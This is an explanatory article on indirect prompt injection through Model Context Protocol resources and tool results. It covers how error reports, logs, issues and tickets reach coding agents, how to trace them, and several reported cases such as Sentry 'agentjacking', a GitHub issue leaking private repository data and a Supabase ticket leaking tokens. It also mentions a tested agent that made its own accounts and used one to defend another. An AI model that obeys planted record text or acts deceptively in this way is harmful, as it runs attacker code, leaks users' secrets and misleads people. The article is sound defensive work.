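# MCP resources as a source of instructions: how files, logs and tickets can steer an AI agent

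## What MCP resources are and why an agent may obey them

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting applications built on large language models to outside data and software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. Products that have since adopted it include Claude, GitHub Copilot and the coding editor Cursor, according to *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to MCP systems (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). The current version of the specification came out on 28 July 2026. That day, Anthropic reported in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that the MCP developer kits were being downloaded more than 400 million times a month.

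MCP lets a program give files, logs, tickets and other records to an AI agent, which is a model that carries out tasks by calling software. People wrote all or part of many of these records. A sentence in one can read like an order, and the agent may obey it even though the user never asked for it.

### Hosts, servers and what servers offer

The host is the application the user works in, such as a coding editor. It runs the model and keeps the conversation. An MCP server is a program that offers data and functions to the host, and it may run on the user's machine or on the internet. The host contains a separate client to connect to each server.

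The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* describes a design in which a server receives only the context it needs and cannot see into other servers. The host, however, gathers what all the clients return. So a server that delivers tickets cannot read a private code repository, but the text of its tickets reaches a model that may well be able to read one.

A server can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are functions the model may call, for example to query a database. Resources are pieces of data, such as a file, a log or a ticket, each identified by a URI (a type of identifier that includes web addresses). Prompts are ready-made messages the user picks, usually by typing a slash command.

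The Model Context Protocol's maintainers classify tools, resources and prompts by who decides when to use them. *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", and *Resources* describes resources as "application-driven" because the host decides how to bring them in. *Prompts* (2026) describes prompts as "user-controlled", but cautions that this label concerns who decides when to use a prompt, and that the server still writes the content. The same caution would fit resources and tools. When a developer clicks on a ticket to add it to the conversation, the click gives the host no information about who wrote the ticket.

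Tools and resources overlap. A tool result, the text a server returns after the model calls one of its functions, can contain a link to a resource or the whole resource. The same error report can therefore reach the model directly as a resource or through a tool result.

### A web team's coding agent

A hypothetical web team uses a coding agent, a model that reads a project, runs commands and changes code with little supervision. The agent reads 40 records a day: 25 error reports from the live site, 10 issues (bug reports and requests in the project's tracker) and 5 files from the team's code repository. It can also read a private repository and open pull requests, which are proposed code changes for others to review.

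That comes to 10,000 records over a working year of 250 days, and an attacker needs only one of them to work.

### One listing and one reading

MCP messages follow JSON-RPC, a format in which one program sends a named request as structured text and another replies. The July version no longer has an opening handshake, so the client must state its protocol version and capabilities in every request (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).

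To find out what the error tracker holds, the client sends a `resources/list` request. Its outer fields are the ones that the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) prescribes for all requests:

- `jsonrpc` gives the version of the message format, always "2.0".
- `id` is a number or string that the reply must repeat, so that the client can match the two.
- `method` holds the name of the operation, here `resources/list`.
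- `params` holds the details. For a listing these are an optional `cursor`, which marks the place to continue from in a long list, and a `_meta` block with the protocol version and the client's capabilities. A server must reject a request that lacks either of the two `_meta` entries.

The reply has the same `jsonrpc` and `id`, plus a `result`. The result's `resultType` is "complete" for a finished answer and "input_required" when the server first needs something more from the client. Its `resources` field contains the list. Each entry has a `uri` and a `name`, and may have a `title` and a `description` for people to read, `icons`, a `mimeType` for the data format and a `size` in bytes. A server can also attach annotations, which are hints about audience, importance and date. The result also has `nextCursor`, for fetching the next page, `ttlMs`, a hint in milliseconds about how long the list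 stays fresh, and `cacheScope`, which determines whether shared intermediaries may keep a copy ("public") or not ("private").

Titles and descriptions are free text too, and the agent receives them before any record is transferred. An error tracker that builds its titles from error messages will pass on whatever those messages contain.

To fetch one record the client sends `resources/read`, with the same outer fields and, in `params`, the `uri` it wants. For one of the web team's error reports the reply might look like this:

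```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "contents": [
      {
        "uri": "errors://web/4812",
        "mimeType": "text/plain",
        "text": "TypeError in profile.js, line 212. Visitor's comment: the page froze when I pressed Save."
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 60000,
    "cacheScope": "private",
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/serverInfo": {
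        "name": "error-tracker",
        "version": "1.4.0"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

`contents` is a list because one read can return several items, such as all the files in a folder. Each item has its address, its format and either `text` or, for images and other binary data, a `blob` of encoded characters.

The site's own software produced the first sentence in the `text` field, and a visitor unknown to the team typed the second. The resource format has no standard field for recording that difference. The reply identifies only the server, under `serverInfo`, and the maintainers warn that this information is self-reported, that the protocol does not verify it, and that implementers should not rely on it for security decisions.

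### Why the text can act as an order

Before each step, the host combines the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools and whatever the servers have returned. The model receives all this as one stream of text and uses it to decide what to do next. According to *MCPGuard* (2025), the model may fail to tell passive data from active instructions. Shen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to MCP itself, which does not enforce a boundary between the two.

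A host can add its own boundary, such as a line before each record that labels it as an error report. This may help, but the label is more text in the same stream, and its effect depends on how developers trained the model.

The web team cannot solve this by making the model ignore every instruction in a record, because the agent reads issues in order to do what people ask in them, such as correcting a date format or renaming a button. Suppose someone asks in one issue for a corrected date format and, a line further down, for the settings file of the private repository to be added to the pull request. Both requests are in plain English in the same field, and both fall under the developer's instruction to deal with today's issues. The difference is in what the writer was entitled to ask for, and the model has to guess that from the text.

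According to *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), MCP agents often treat retrieved content as authoritative context for the task, so planted text can steer their reasoning. This breaks no access rule, because the agent uses permissions it already has.

Security researchers call this prompt injection and distinguish two forms. In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the model instructions through its ordinary input, for instance by typing them into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task for someone else, and that person's ordinary request triggers the attack. A direct attack on the web team would require access to the agent's chat, while an indirect one would require a way to get text into any of the 40 records.

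Shen and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 in which a file in a public GitHub repository contained planted text. A developer's assistant read the file through a tool for reading repositories, then called another tool and sent out data from private repositories. Sandboxing did not stop the leak because the agent itself was the privileged program carrying out these actions.

### What the specification covers

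The security section for resources in the Model Context Protocol has five points. Servers must validate all resource addresses, and binary data needs proper encoding. Sensitive resources should have access controls, and permissions should be checked before operations. Servers that deliver files must also clean the file paths, so that a request cannot reach outside the permitted folder.

Four of these five points protect data from a requester who should not have it, and the one on encoding is meant to keep bytes intact in transit. None of them addresses the danger that a planted instruction in the data poses to whoever requested it. The maintainers' working draft of the Model Context Protocol after the July release has the same five points.

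The Model Context Protocol's page on tools comes closest to filling the gap. It requires servers to "sanitize tool outputs" and advises clients to validate results before passing them to the model, but neither line explains what an unsanitized output looks like. The only validation the page describes in detail is checking structured results against a schema, which defines their expected shape. A planted instruction easily passes that check wherever the schema calls for a string. Both rules also cover only tool results, and the resources page has no equivalent for a host that fetches the same error report with `resources/read`.

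The Model Context Protocol devotes one sentence to the security of prompts, requiring implementers to validate inputs and outputs carefully to prevent "injection attacks" or unauthorised access. The sentence doesn't specify which kind of injection, and it applies only to prompts.

In the general rules of the Model Context Protocol, the maintainers tell implementers to treat icons, both the image and its metadata, as untrusted input. On the tools page, they say the same of the annotations that describe a tool's behaviour, unless these come from a trusted server. They give no such warning about the text of a resource, although it is far more likely than an icon to change what an agent does.

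The Model Context Protocol's separate guide, *Security Best Practices* (2025), from the November 2025 edition, mostly covers logins, access tokens and servers that run on the user's machine. It discusses prompt injection under session hijacking, where an attacker who has obtained a session identifier puts a message into a queue, and the client receives it and acts on it. The one form of prompt injection that the guide explains in detail therefore depends on protocol-level sessions, which the current version of the protocol, from July 2026, removed.

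The omission is defensible. A message format can't tell a proper request from a planted one any better than the model can, and the Model Context Protocol maintainers make the host responsible for enforcing security policy. They also acknowledge on the specification's front page that MCP "cannot enforce" its general principles of consent, privacy and tool safety at the protocol level. But the people who build hosts need to know that the job is theirs. A developer could fully follow the security section for resources and still have no defence against an instruction planted in an error report.

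### Who put the instruction there

What a team can do about an instruction from a server depends on who put it there. The simplest case is a malicious server. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes what the developer of such a server can do. Through resources, they can flood the client with oversized responses or suggest altered addresses so that the user opens the wrong object. Through prompts, they can append instructions to the message the user selected so that the model acts against the user's wishes.

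A server that passes inspection at installation can still become harmful later. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server alongside a trusted one. The malicious server presented a harmless instruction when the user installed it, switched to a harmful one after its second use, and got the client to expose WhatsApp messages. The defence is to choose servers carefully and notice when they change, but this is hard because MCP does not require servers to prove their identity cryptographically.

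The web team's error tracker, by contrast, is an honest server. It stores what visitors send and returns it on request, as its makers intended, but a visitor's comment may still contain an order. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) studies honest servers like this one and leaves out malicious servers and direct injection. It assumes a remote attacker who cannot alter the server, the client or the model, but can place text where a tool may later fetch it. The attacker can publish the text openly, post it through a legitimate account on a platform that requires a login, or get it into an upstream file that the user or a tool later retrieves.

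The paper distinguishes the source, which the attacker controls, from the medium the tool uses to reach it. A company's own tracker can be uncompromised and still carry a stranger's text. The paper calls the property worth protecting "context integrity". A system has it when a safeguard keeps the model from treating text controlled by a remote attacker as instructions.

Vetting a server does not make its output trustworthy, so the NSA advises treating every output as untrusted input to the next step, even when it comes from a component that has passed review. Shen and colleagues say the host should isolate outside content from the rest of the context.

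Some servers are supposed to give instructions. They can offer prompts, and an optional extension, Skills over MCP, lets them deliver skills, which are folders of written instructions for agents. A host that treated everything from servers only as data would make both prompts and skills useless.

Prompts also obscure who is speaking. Each message in a prompt has a role, "user" or "assistant", so text that the server's author wrote can enter the conversation as the user's. A prompt message can also contain an embedded resource, so a template for fixing an issue could include the issue's text and put a stranger's words in the user's role.

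One server can deliver both kinds of text. Suppose the web team gets issues and repository files from the same code-hosting server. The issues may come from strangers, while the repository may contain files the team wrote for the agent to follow. Trusting the whole server would let strangers give the agent orders too, but distrusting it would make the agent ignore the team's own rules.

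## Tracing how resource text reaches the model

A visitor's comment in an error report can reach the model's context (the text the model works from at each step) by several routes. A developer may attach the report, the agent may fetch it during a task, or a tool may return it in response to another query. Each route appears differently in the logs and to the user, so a team that monitors only one can miss most of what the model reads.

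### The user picks a resource

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, typing `@` opens a menu that lists resources alongside local files. A reference has the form `@server:protocol://resource/path`, so the web team's error report would be `@error-tracker:errors://web/4812`. According to Anthropic's May 2026 documentation, Claude Code automatically fetches referenced resources and includes them as attachments. The current edition has the same sentence but adds an exception for the non-interactive mode, `claude -p`, where the mention stays plain text.

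The menu helps the developer find report 4812 but doesn't display its full text, so the developer can attach the report without reading the comment at the end.

In June 2026, VS Code's documentation said that users of Microsoft's code editor could attach a resource through the menu Add Context > MCP Resources, or browse the available resources with a command. GitHub gives repository content as an example of what its MCP server offers there. But according to VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*, this way of attaching resources is part of the "Local harness", a deprecated program for running agents in the editor, and Microsoft will remove the harness in February 2027.

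Its replacement, the Copilot harness, reads resources only for MCP Apps, which are interactive pages that a server supplies and the editor displays in the chat. The guide advises server authors to put content the agent needs in a tool result. An MCP App can add context to the chat as an attachment, so a record could still reach the model that way.

### The host includes it unasked

The Model Context Protocol also permits "automatic context inclusion", in which the host chooses resources by its own rules or lets the model select them. The user may not see this happen. A server can try to influence the choice with the `priority` annotation, where a value of 1 means "effectively required". A host that always followed this hint would let the server decide what the model reads.

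A third-party test suggests that this route was rare in October 2025. The first version of Glama's *MCP Resources Support Research Report* (2025), compiled with help from search agents, said that Claude Code fully reads resources when the user mentions them with `@`. Glama withdrew this claim the same day. In a test with the DollhouseMCP server, Claude Code called `resources/list` and received three resources, but never called `resources/read`. Claude Desktop and VS Code read a resource only after the user attached it by hand, and Glama found no major host that read resources automatically.

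Glama's second piece of evidence was a count of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Claude Code used about 24,000 tokens for the server, which Glama attributed to tool descriptions alone. Glama expected 72,000 if the model had also received a 48-kilobyte resource, but that total wrongly counts each kilobyte as 1,000 tokens. At roughly four characters per token, 48 kilobytes of English is about 12,000 tokens, so the total should have been closer to 36,000. If Glama was right about the tool descriptions, the measured figure is still too low for the resource to have been in the context.

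The protocol log is better evidence, but Glama doesn't make clear whether anyone picked a resource with `@` during logging. The test therefore shows that Claude Code didn't load resources unasked, but is much weaker evidence of what happened when a user chose one. Glama did cite a reported bug that would have stopped Claude Code from reading the resource even then, and called Anthropic's sentence about attachments "aspirational, not factual". Anthropic still uses that sentence. A team that relies on resources being attached, or on them not being attached, should test the version it runs.

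Some text from servers loads without being requested. At the start of a session, Claude Code gives the model the tool names and each server's own instructions, which it cuts at 4,096 characters by default. The server's author writes these, so a visitor's comment shouldn't appear there. A server can also push messages, such as monitoring alerts or chat messages, into a session through what Anthropic calls channels, if the user enabled them at startup. A server can't use channels if it connects with the July 2026 version of the protocol, but it can with an earlier version.

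### The model fetches it

When a connected server supports resources, Claude Code gives the model functions to list and read them. If the developer asks why the profile page is failing, the model might look through the error tracker and open report 4812, even though the developer didn't name it.

Google's command-line agent works the same way. Gemini CLI's *MCP resource tools* describes two functions, `list_mcp_resources` and `read_mcp_resource`. The first gives the model the addresses and descriptions of the resources on all connected servers. The second calls `resources/read` and puts the text into the model's context, or a placeholder if the data is binary. Neither asks the user for confirmation, because both are read-only. That is true as far as the server's data goes, but the text that comes back can change what the model does next. (Google planned to replace Gemini CLI with another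 program, Antigravity CLI, for unpaid and Google One users on 18 June 2026, so this description doesn't fit everyone who once used it.)

Not every host maker liked this design. In a forum thread about Cursor, *MCP resources not working in 0.46.9*, someone apparently from the company's team wrote that turning resources into functions for the model was "def not the right approach" and that developers who needed this should build tools instead.

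The model can read resources that don't appear in a resource list. Claude Code leaves the pages for MCP Apps out of its lists but will still read one by its address. A server can also publish templates, which are addresses with a blank to fill in, such as `errors://web/{number}`, so it doesn't have to list each record.

### A tool result brings it along

A tool can return a link to a resource with a short extract and leave the host to fetch the rest later. The tax-software company Clear compares this with returning the full text of a Google Drive file, and notes that one advantage of the link is that the host can save the file to disk, where the agent can search it with its local tools. The June 2025 version of the protocol introduced these links, according to the page of a conference talk (AI Engineer, 2025).

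For the web team, a tool that lists the day's errors could return this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 14,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "1 new error. Visitor's comment: the page froze when I pressed Save."
      },
      {
        "type": "resource_link",
        "uri": "errors://web/4812",
        "name": "Error 4812"
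      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The visitor's comment has now reached the host without a `resources/read` request. The link might lead to one later, or the model might never follow it.

Users may see more or less of a tool result, even within one host. Claude Code moves a call that runs for more than two minutes into the background and gives the model the result when it arrives. Some servers can also run long jobs themselves, a feature Anthropic is testing in public beta. The model receives the result of such a job, but the transcript shows only a line reporting that the job has ended. If the model is idle when the result arrives, it starts working on it unprompted.

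### A record changes and the host reads again

A host can ask a server to report changes to particular records. In the July 2026 version, it sends a `subscriptions/listen` request with their addresses, and the server confirms it. When a record changes, the server sends `notifications/resources/updated`, which contains the record's address but none of the new text, so the host has to call `resources/read` again to get the text. Older connections use `resources/subscribe` instead, as in the November 2025 edition (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A search of the logs should cover both requests, because Claude Code still connects to many servers in the old way.

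A client's subscription to a resource doesn't prove that the model received anything. In *MCP resources support*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, a user complained that Cursor tried to subscribe to resources even though, as far as the user knew, it didn't support them. VS Code's older client uses updates to show the user a changed resource in the editor, so an update doesn't prove that the model received the text either.

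Claude Code's documentation describes a different notice, `list_changed`, which a server sends when it adds or removes tools, prompts or resources. In an interactive terminal session, Claude Code then fetches the updated list. In a `claude -p` run, it refreshes only the list of tools, so its list of resources can go out of date during the run.

### Cached, shortened and edited text

Suppose a reviewer on the web team checks report 4812 at 10:00:00 and finds it harmless. The server's reply has a `ttlMs` of 60,000, so a host that caches the reply may treat it as fresh for one minute. At 10:00:20 the visitor edits the comment. An agent that reads the report at 10:00:40 may still get the text the reviewer saw, but one that reads it at 10:02 gets the new text, which nobody has checked.

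Caching can also delay the removal of planted text. If the team deletes a planted comment at 10:00:20, a cached copy may still deliver it until 10:01. With a `cacheScope` of "public", shared intermediaries may also hold copies, which deleting the comment from the tracker doesn't remove. Lists can stay out of date for longer. The specification's example list reply is public and has a lifetime of five minutes, so a title with planted text could still be delivered after its record is deleted.

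Neither field identifies a version of the text. The `lastModified` annotation gives a date, but the server supplies it and may leave it out. To be sure the model gets the reviewed text, the host has to compare that text with the current one itself, for instance by computing a hash (a short fingerprint that changes when the text does) at review and again before use. Later corrections to the record don't change text that is already in a conversation, so the surest remedy is to start a new one.

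Size limits also change how text reaches the model. By default, if a successful text result from a tool exceeds 25,000 tokens or 50,000 characters, Claude Code saves it to a file and gives the model the file's path instead. The model opens the file when it needs the content, so it reads any planted text from the user's own disk, using a function for reading files. A server's developer can raise a tool's character limit to as much as 500,000.

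When a tool's error message is longer than about 11,000 characters, Claude Code keeps the first 5,000 and the last 5,000 and marks how many it removed. If a tool failed and returned a 20,000-character error report as its error message, Claude Code would remove the middle 10,000 characters. The visitor's comment comes last in the web team's reports, so the model would still receive it but would miss part of the software's own output.

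### Resource reads and tool results as evidence

Most documented attacks delivered the planted text in a tool result rather than through `resources/read`. In the GitHub case from early 2025, the assistant read the file with a repository tool. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* assumes that a tool may fetch the attacker's text. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* also starts with a user asking the model about a particular issue or public pull request.

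One likely reason is that few servers offer resources. Wullems (2025), a developer, informally checked some of the most popular servers in the MCP Registry, a public directory, and couldn't find one that did. Microsoft's advice to put content in tool results also gives server authors a reason not to offer resources.

The basic finding that a model may obey text planted in a record also applies to resource reads, because the comment enters the same stream of text whichever request fetches it, and the agent has the same permissions.

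Attack success rates measured on tool results don't carry over so easily to attached resources. A host may put an attachment next to the user's message and a tool result under the call that produced it, with different labels. Developers may have trained a model to be wary of tool results but not of attachments. The attacker's chance of getting text to the model also differs, since a resource that only users can attach has to look worth attaching. The measured rate could therefore be too high or too low for attached resources, and only testing the host in question would show which.

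When the model itself reads a resource, the resource text differs little from a tool result. Gemini CLI's read function sends `resources/read` to the server and returns the text to the model as the function's output. Findings about tool results therefore apply most directly to this case, even though the protocol log records a resource read.

### Tracing one error report

The web team can find out which routes its own agent uses by planting a harmless marker and following it.

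1. Submit a test error through the public site, with a comment that ends in a made-up string such as `kestrel-4812`. The string should occur nowhere else and ask for nothing. Use a different one in each field a visitor can fill, so that a marker in the error's title can't be confused with one in the comment. Going through the public site also reveals whether the site shortens or alters the text.
2. Turn on logging before the run. VS Code has a setting for its agent debug logs, and VS Code's *Debug chat interactions* warns that "Capture is not retroactive". For Claude Code, Anthropic documents a debug log that `claude --debug` produces. If these logs lack the full protocol messages, record the messages at the server or with a proxy, a program that passes them on and keeps a copy.
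3. Start a new conversation for each route and trigger only that one. Otherwise a marker left over from an earlier run can look like a new arrival.
4. Search the protocol messages for the marker and write down which request brought it.
5. Search what the host sent to the model. VS Code's Chat Debug view separates the system prompt, the user prompt, attached context and tool responses, so the marker's position shows how it got in.
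6. Change the marker in the tracker and repeat the run, once within the `ttlMs` period and once after it, to see whether the old or the new text arrives.

A team that sends Claude Code's model requests through its own gateway can search them there, though a gateway can also change how tools load. Asking the model whether it can see `kestrel-4812` is less reliable, because the question may prompt it to fetch the report. The logs can contain source code and other sensitive data, so they need careful handling.

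The combinations to expect are these:

| How the text arrives | Request in the protocol log | Where the marker turns up |
|---|---|---|
| The user attaches the report | `resources/read` | Attached context |
| The model calls a read function | `resources/read` | Function output |
| A tool returns the text | `tools/call` | Tool response |
| The host saves a long tool result to a file | `tools/call`, and nothing more when the model opens the file | Output of the file-reading function |
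| The host fetches an `https://` resource directly from the web, as the protocol allows | None | Depends on the host |

Suppose the web team first attaches report 4812 by hand. The log contains a `resources/read` request, and the marker is in the attached context. In a new conversation, a developer asks the agent to deal with today's errors. The agent calls the tool that lists them, and the marker appears in the tool's response, but the log contains no `resources/read` request.

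A team that searched only for `resources/read` would have wrongly concluded from the second run that visitors' comments don't reach the model. This mistake is easy to make when reviewing "MCP resources", and it can leave the same gap in defences. If developers attach 2 of the day's 25 error reports and the agent gets the other 23 through the tool, a filter on `resources/read` checks only 8% of them.

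A `resources/read` request doesn't prove that the model saw the text. In VS Code, the request may have served an MCP App or a user browsing in the editor. The protocol log records how the text reached the host, but confirming that it reached the model requires checking the model's context.

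## Listing who can write to each log, ticket and issue

Once the web team knows which records reach its agent, it has to work out who could have written the text in them. Different parts of a single record can come from different sources. In error report 4812, the tracker assigned the number, the site's software appears to have sent the error message, and a visitor typed the comment. The team therefore needs to list each field with the least trusted person who can fill it.

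Who can write to a field matters much more than who usually does, because an attacker can write the next comment even if 999 out of 1,000 earlier ones came from honest customers.

### Four classes of writer

Four classes are enough for most set-ups:

- Anyone: people who can send text without an account, for example through a feedback form, an email address or a public interface for error reports.
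- Registered outsiders: people who need an account but whom the organisation didn't choose, such as customers who open support tickets or GitHub users who comment on a public repository.
- Staff: employees and contractors to whom the organisation has given write access.
- The server's operator: whoever runs the MCP server and the service behind it, and so writes the tool descriptions, fixed headings and record numbers.

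A field is outsider-writable if anyone or a registered outsider can fill it. All the text passes through the operator's systems, so the operator could change any field. The list therefore names the operator only where nobody else can write. If the operator is another company, the team already chose to trust that company when connecting the server.

Registration is a weak barrier. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that in July 2026, an AI agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing created its own GitHub accounts and email addresses. The agent then used a second account to defend the first in a discussion. It is still useful to list registered outsiders separately from "anyone", because a team can block an account or look up what else it has posted.

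### Filling in the list

1. Take the fields from what the server returns, using the logs from the tracing test. The tracker's web page may hide fields that the agent receives, such as tags or the reporter's display name. Include titles, which also appear in listings.
2. Look for every way to fill each field. A ticket may accept text from a web form, an email address, a programming interface and an automatic import from another tracker. Comments and later edits count as well as the first version.
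3. Write down the least trusted class that can use any of these ways in.
4. If software builds a field from other fields, give it the least trusted class among its sources. A title made from an error message gets the error message's class, and so does a summary that a model wrote after reading the message.
5. Test the answer from outside. Log out, or open a new account with no special rights, and try to put a harmless marker in the field.
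6. Repeat the check when something changes, for example when a repository becomes public or someone connects a new support form.

If nobody knows who can fill a field, the team should put it down as "anyone" until a test shows otherwise.

This method's weak point is copied text. When a support worker pastes a customer's email into an internal ticket, the tracker records the worker as the author, even though the customer wrote the words. If staff do this routinely, the field belongs with those that customers can write to, but the list won't reflect occasional pastes.

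### Why a login does not keep strangers' words out

Only staff can log in to the web team's error tracker, and the MCP server requires a valid token before it returns anything. These controls limit who can read reports but not who can send them. The tracker has to accept reports from the browsers of people without accounts, because that is where the pages crash.

The blog post *Agentjacking* (2026) notes that the security features MCP gained in 2025, such as logins based on the OAuth 2.1 standard, have the same limit. It also cites the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which found the same exposure in issue trackers, customer support queues, code review platforms and services that collect logs.

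### The Sentry case

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) described how a stranger could use Sentry to run code on a developer's machine. The security company called the attack "agentjacking".

A web page sends its errors to Sentry using a Data Source Name (DSN), an address that contains a key. The key is write-only, so anyone who has it can submit reports but can't read them. Sentry documents DSNs as safe to put in a page's JavaScript, where any visitor can find them, and this is correct as far as keeping the reports secret goes.

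The attacker uses the key to report an error that never happened, and Sentry accepts it like a real one. The attacker controls the message, tags, context, stack trace (the list of functions running when the error occurred) and several other fields, according to HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*. If the web team's tracker accepts reports sent with a public key, a stranger could have written the sentence about `profile.js` in report 4812, which seemed to come from the site's own software.

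Tenet's fake report imitated Sentry's own advice. The researchers put formatted text into the message and the names of context fields, so the report looked like Sentry's standard template when Sentry's MCP server returned it. One section, presented as the resolution, gave a command to run.

A developer then asked the agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues. The agent fetched the report through MCP, mistook the false section for guidance from Sentry and ran the command. The command downloaded a package from npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, and ran it with the developer's permissions. The attacker didn't have to break into the developer's company or Sentry.

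A malicious package running with those rights could read environment variables, which often hold access keys, as well as Git credentials and the addresses of private repositories, and send them to an attacker. HEAL Security reports that Tenet's test package looked for sensitive material, checked the sizes of some configuration files and sent Tenet only limited metadata, under headers that identified it as a security scan.

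#### What the figures cover

All the figures come from Tenet, which sells protection for AI agents. It found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys that would accept injected reports, and says more than 100 agents acted on such reports in controlled testing. But an organisation with an exposed key is open to this attack only if someone there lets an agent read its Sentry reports, and a search for public keys can't show whether anyone does.

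Tenet's best-known figure is a success rate of 85%, but reports disagree about which agents it covers. The Hacker News (2026) applies it to some of the most widely used coding assistants, and Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* names Claude Code, Cursor and Codex among them. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, applies it to Claude Code alone. The opening summary of Tenet's post mentions Claude Code and Cursor but gives no percentage. The view that the figure covers several agents has more support, though the figure still wouldn't show how they compared.

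It is also unclear what the 85% is a percentage of. The Hacker News reports that Tenet tested the attack against more than 100 organisations. If 85% of about 100 attempts worked, about 85 agents obeyed, but Tenet says more than 100 did. Both figures can describe the same tests only if there were nearly 120 attempts.

Another problem is that the test package reported back only when an agent ran it. Tenet would not have known about agents that read the report and refused to run the package, or that never opened the report. To calculate a success rate, it needed another way to count failures, such as runs on its own machines. The 85% may therefore come from different runs than the 100 agents. The figure is good evidence that the attack often worked on popular agents in mid-2026, but a team shouldn't use it as the probability that the attack would work on its own agents.

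#### Telling the agent to ignore untrusted data

Tenet also tried telling agents to ignore untrusted data. Callahan quotes the company as saying that agents ran the attacker's code even when detailed system prompts and skills contained this instruction. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* also reports that agents ran the code after being told to ignore it.

The warning may have helped a little, but we'd need success rates with and without it to tell. It clearly wasn't enough to rely on. One likely reason is that "ignore untrusted data" leaves the model to decide which data is untrusted, and Tenet had formatted the planted section to look like one of Sentry's. The writer list takes that decision away from the model. If the list shows that a stranger can fill the message field, the host can treat that field as untrusted, however official the text looks.

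#### Sentry's answer

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June 2026. By Tenet's account, Sentry acknowledged it the same day but declined to fix the root cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry turned on a global filter that blocks one string from Tenet's tests, but an attacker could get past it by changing the wording. HEAL Security adds that Sentry said a defence belonged in middleware on the model's side. According to *Agentjacking*, Tenet was still the only source for Sentry's position in mid-June.

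Sentry has a good argument for accepting error reports from anyone, since it can't ask every visitor whose page crashes to log in. The argument is weaker for its MCP server's output, because Sentry knows which headings it generated and which text came from outside, and the server could return the two in separate fields. The model might still obey a stranger's text, but the stranger would find it harder to pass that text off as Sentry's.

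### When a program copies a stranger's words

Tenet followed up in August 2026 with similar attacks on other monitoring services. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes one that uses the logs of Cloudflare, a company whose firewall filters traffic to websites. When the firewall blocks a request, it copies the request word for word into a log, so an agent that reviews the log reads the blocked text.

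Anyone who can send the website a request can choose some of the words in that log's entries. A team that checked only write permissions would miss this, because only the firewall can add entries. The list should therefore give "anyone" for the request fields and "operator" for the time and the firewall's verdict. Datadog, another monitoring service, also has public keys for sending data, so its records need the same check.

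The original writer can be even harder to identify when a model passes the text on. Sentry has an AI agent called Seer that reads error reports and suggests fixes. SecurityWeek reports that in another of Tenet's attacks, Seer read a crafted report and presented its false fix as Seer's own suggestion. A coding agent that relied on Seer then ran the attacker's code. Sentry's own software wrote the suggestion, but that field must still be classed as "anyone" because Seer had read text that anyone could submit.

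This can also happen within a single company's workflow. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Elad Meged of the security company Novee describes workflows that run OpenAI's Codex CLI in several stages with a shared workspace. One stage writes files, and the next treats them as trusted context. If the first stage read a stranger's pull request, the team should classify that stage's files as written by the stranger.

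### Issues and tickets that steered agents

#### A GitHub issue

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) demonstrated an attack through GitHub's official MCP server. The planted instructions were in an issue in a public repository, where any GitHub user could have written them. The victim asked an agent in Claude Desktop to look at the repository's issues. The server used the victim's own account, so the agent could also read private repositories (heise online, *Attack via GitHub MCP server*). The agent followed the planted instructions, collected personal information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request that anyone could read.

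In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. The writer list covers only the second of these. The team can use it to see which records could supply malicious instructions, but the agent's permissions determine how much harm follows.

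The server had no coding error to correct. *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, published by DevClass, reports that Invariant's researchers called the problem architectural. They said developers could avoid it by checking each action before approving it, but suspected that many choose "always allow" instead. GitHub has since given its server an optional lockdown mode, which withholds text in public repositories if its author has no right to change the code there. This stops the agent from reading what registered outsiders write, but for the web team it would also remove the bug reports that outsiders send in, which are part of the agent's work.

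Pull requests carry the same risk as issues, because an outsider writes the description. Meged planted commands in pull request descriptions and tested them on the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Anthropic's workflow leaked secrets. In the attack he describes, a bot reads the description before any person does, gets the commands approved and posts the output to the thread.

Anthropic paid Meged for each finding and patched it, but he says that in the final round he could still recover secrets through a channel that none of the earlier fixes had closed. Google published an advisory with the maximum severity score of 10.0 and called its change an "Update to the Trust Model". Meged prefers Google's wording because it identifies a structural problem, whereas paying for each bug can suggest that the matter is closed.

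#### A Supabase support ticket

In 2025 the security company General Analysis built a mock customer support system on Supabase, a hosted database service. In the demonstration, a customer opened a support ticket and addressed part of it to the developer's coding agent. The support workers' accounts couldn't read the table that held access tokens for other services, but the developer's agent could, because it connected through Supabase's MCP server with a key that bypasses the database's row-by-row access rules.

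When the developer asked Cursor to show the latest tickets, the agent read the customer's message, looked up the tokens and added them to the same ticket as a reply. The customer only had to reload the page to see them. The attacker needed no server of their own because they could use the same ticket to send the instruction and receive the data.

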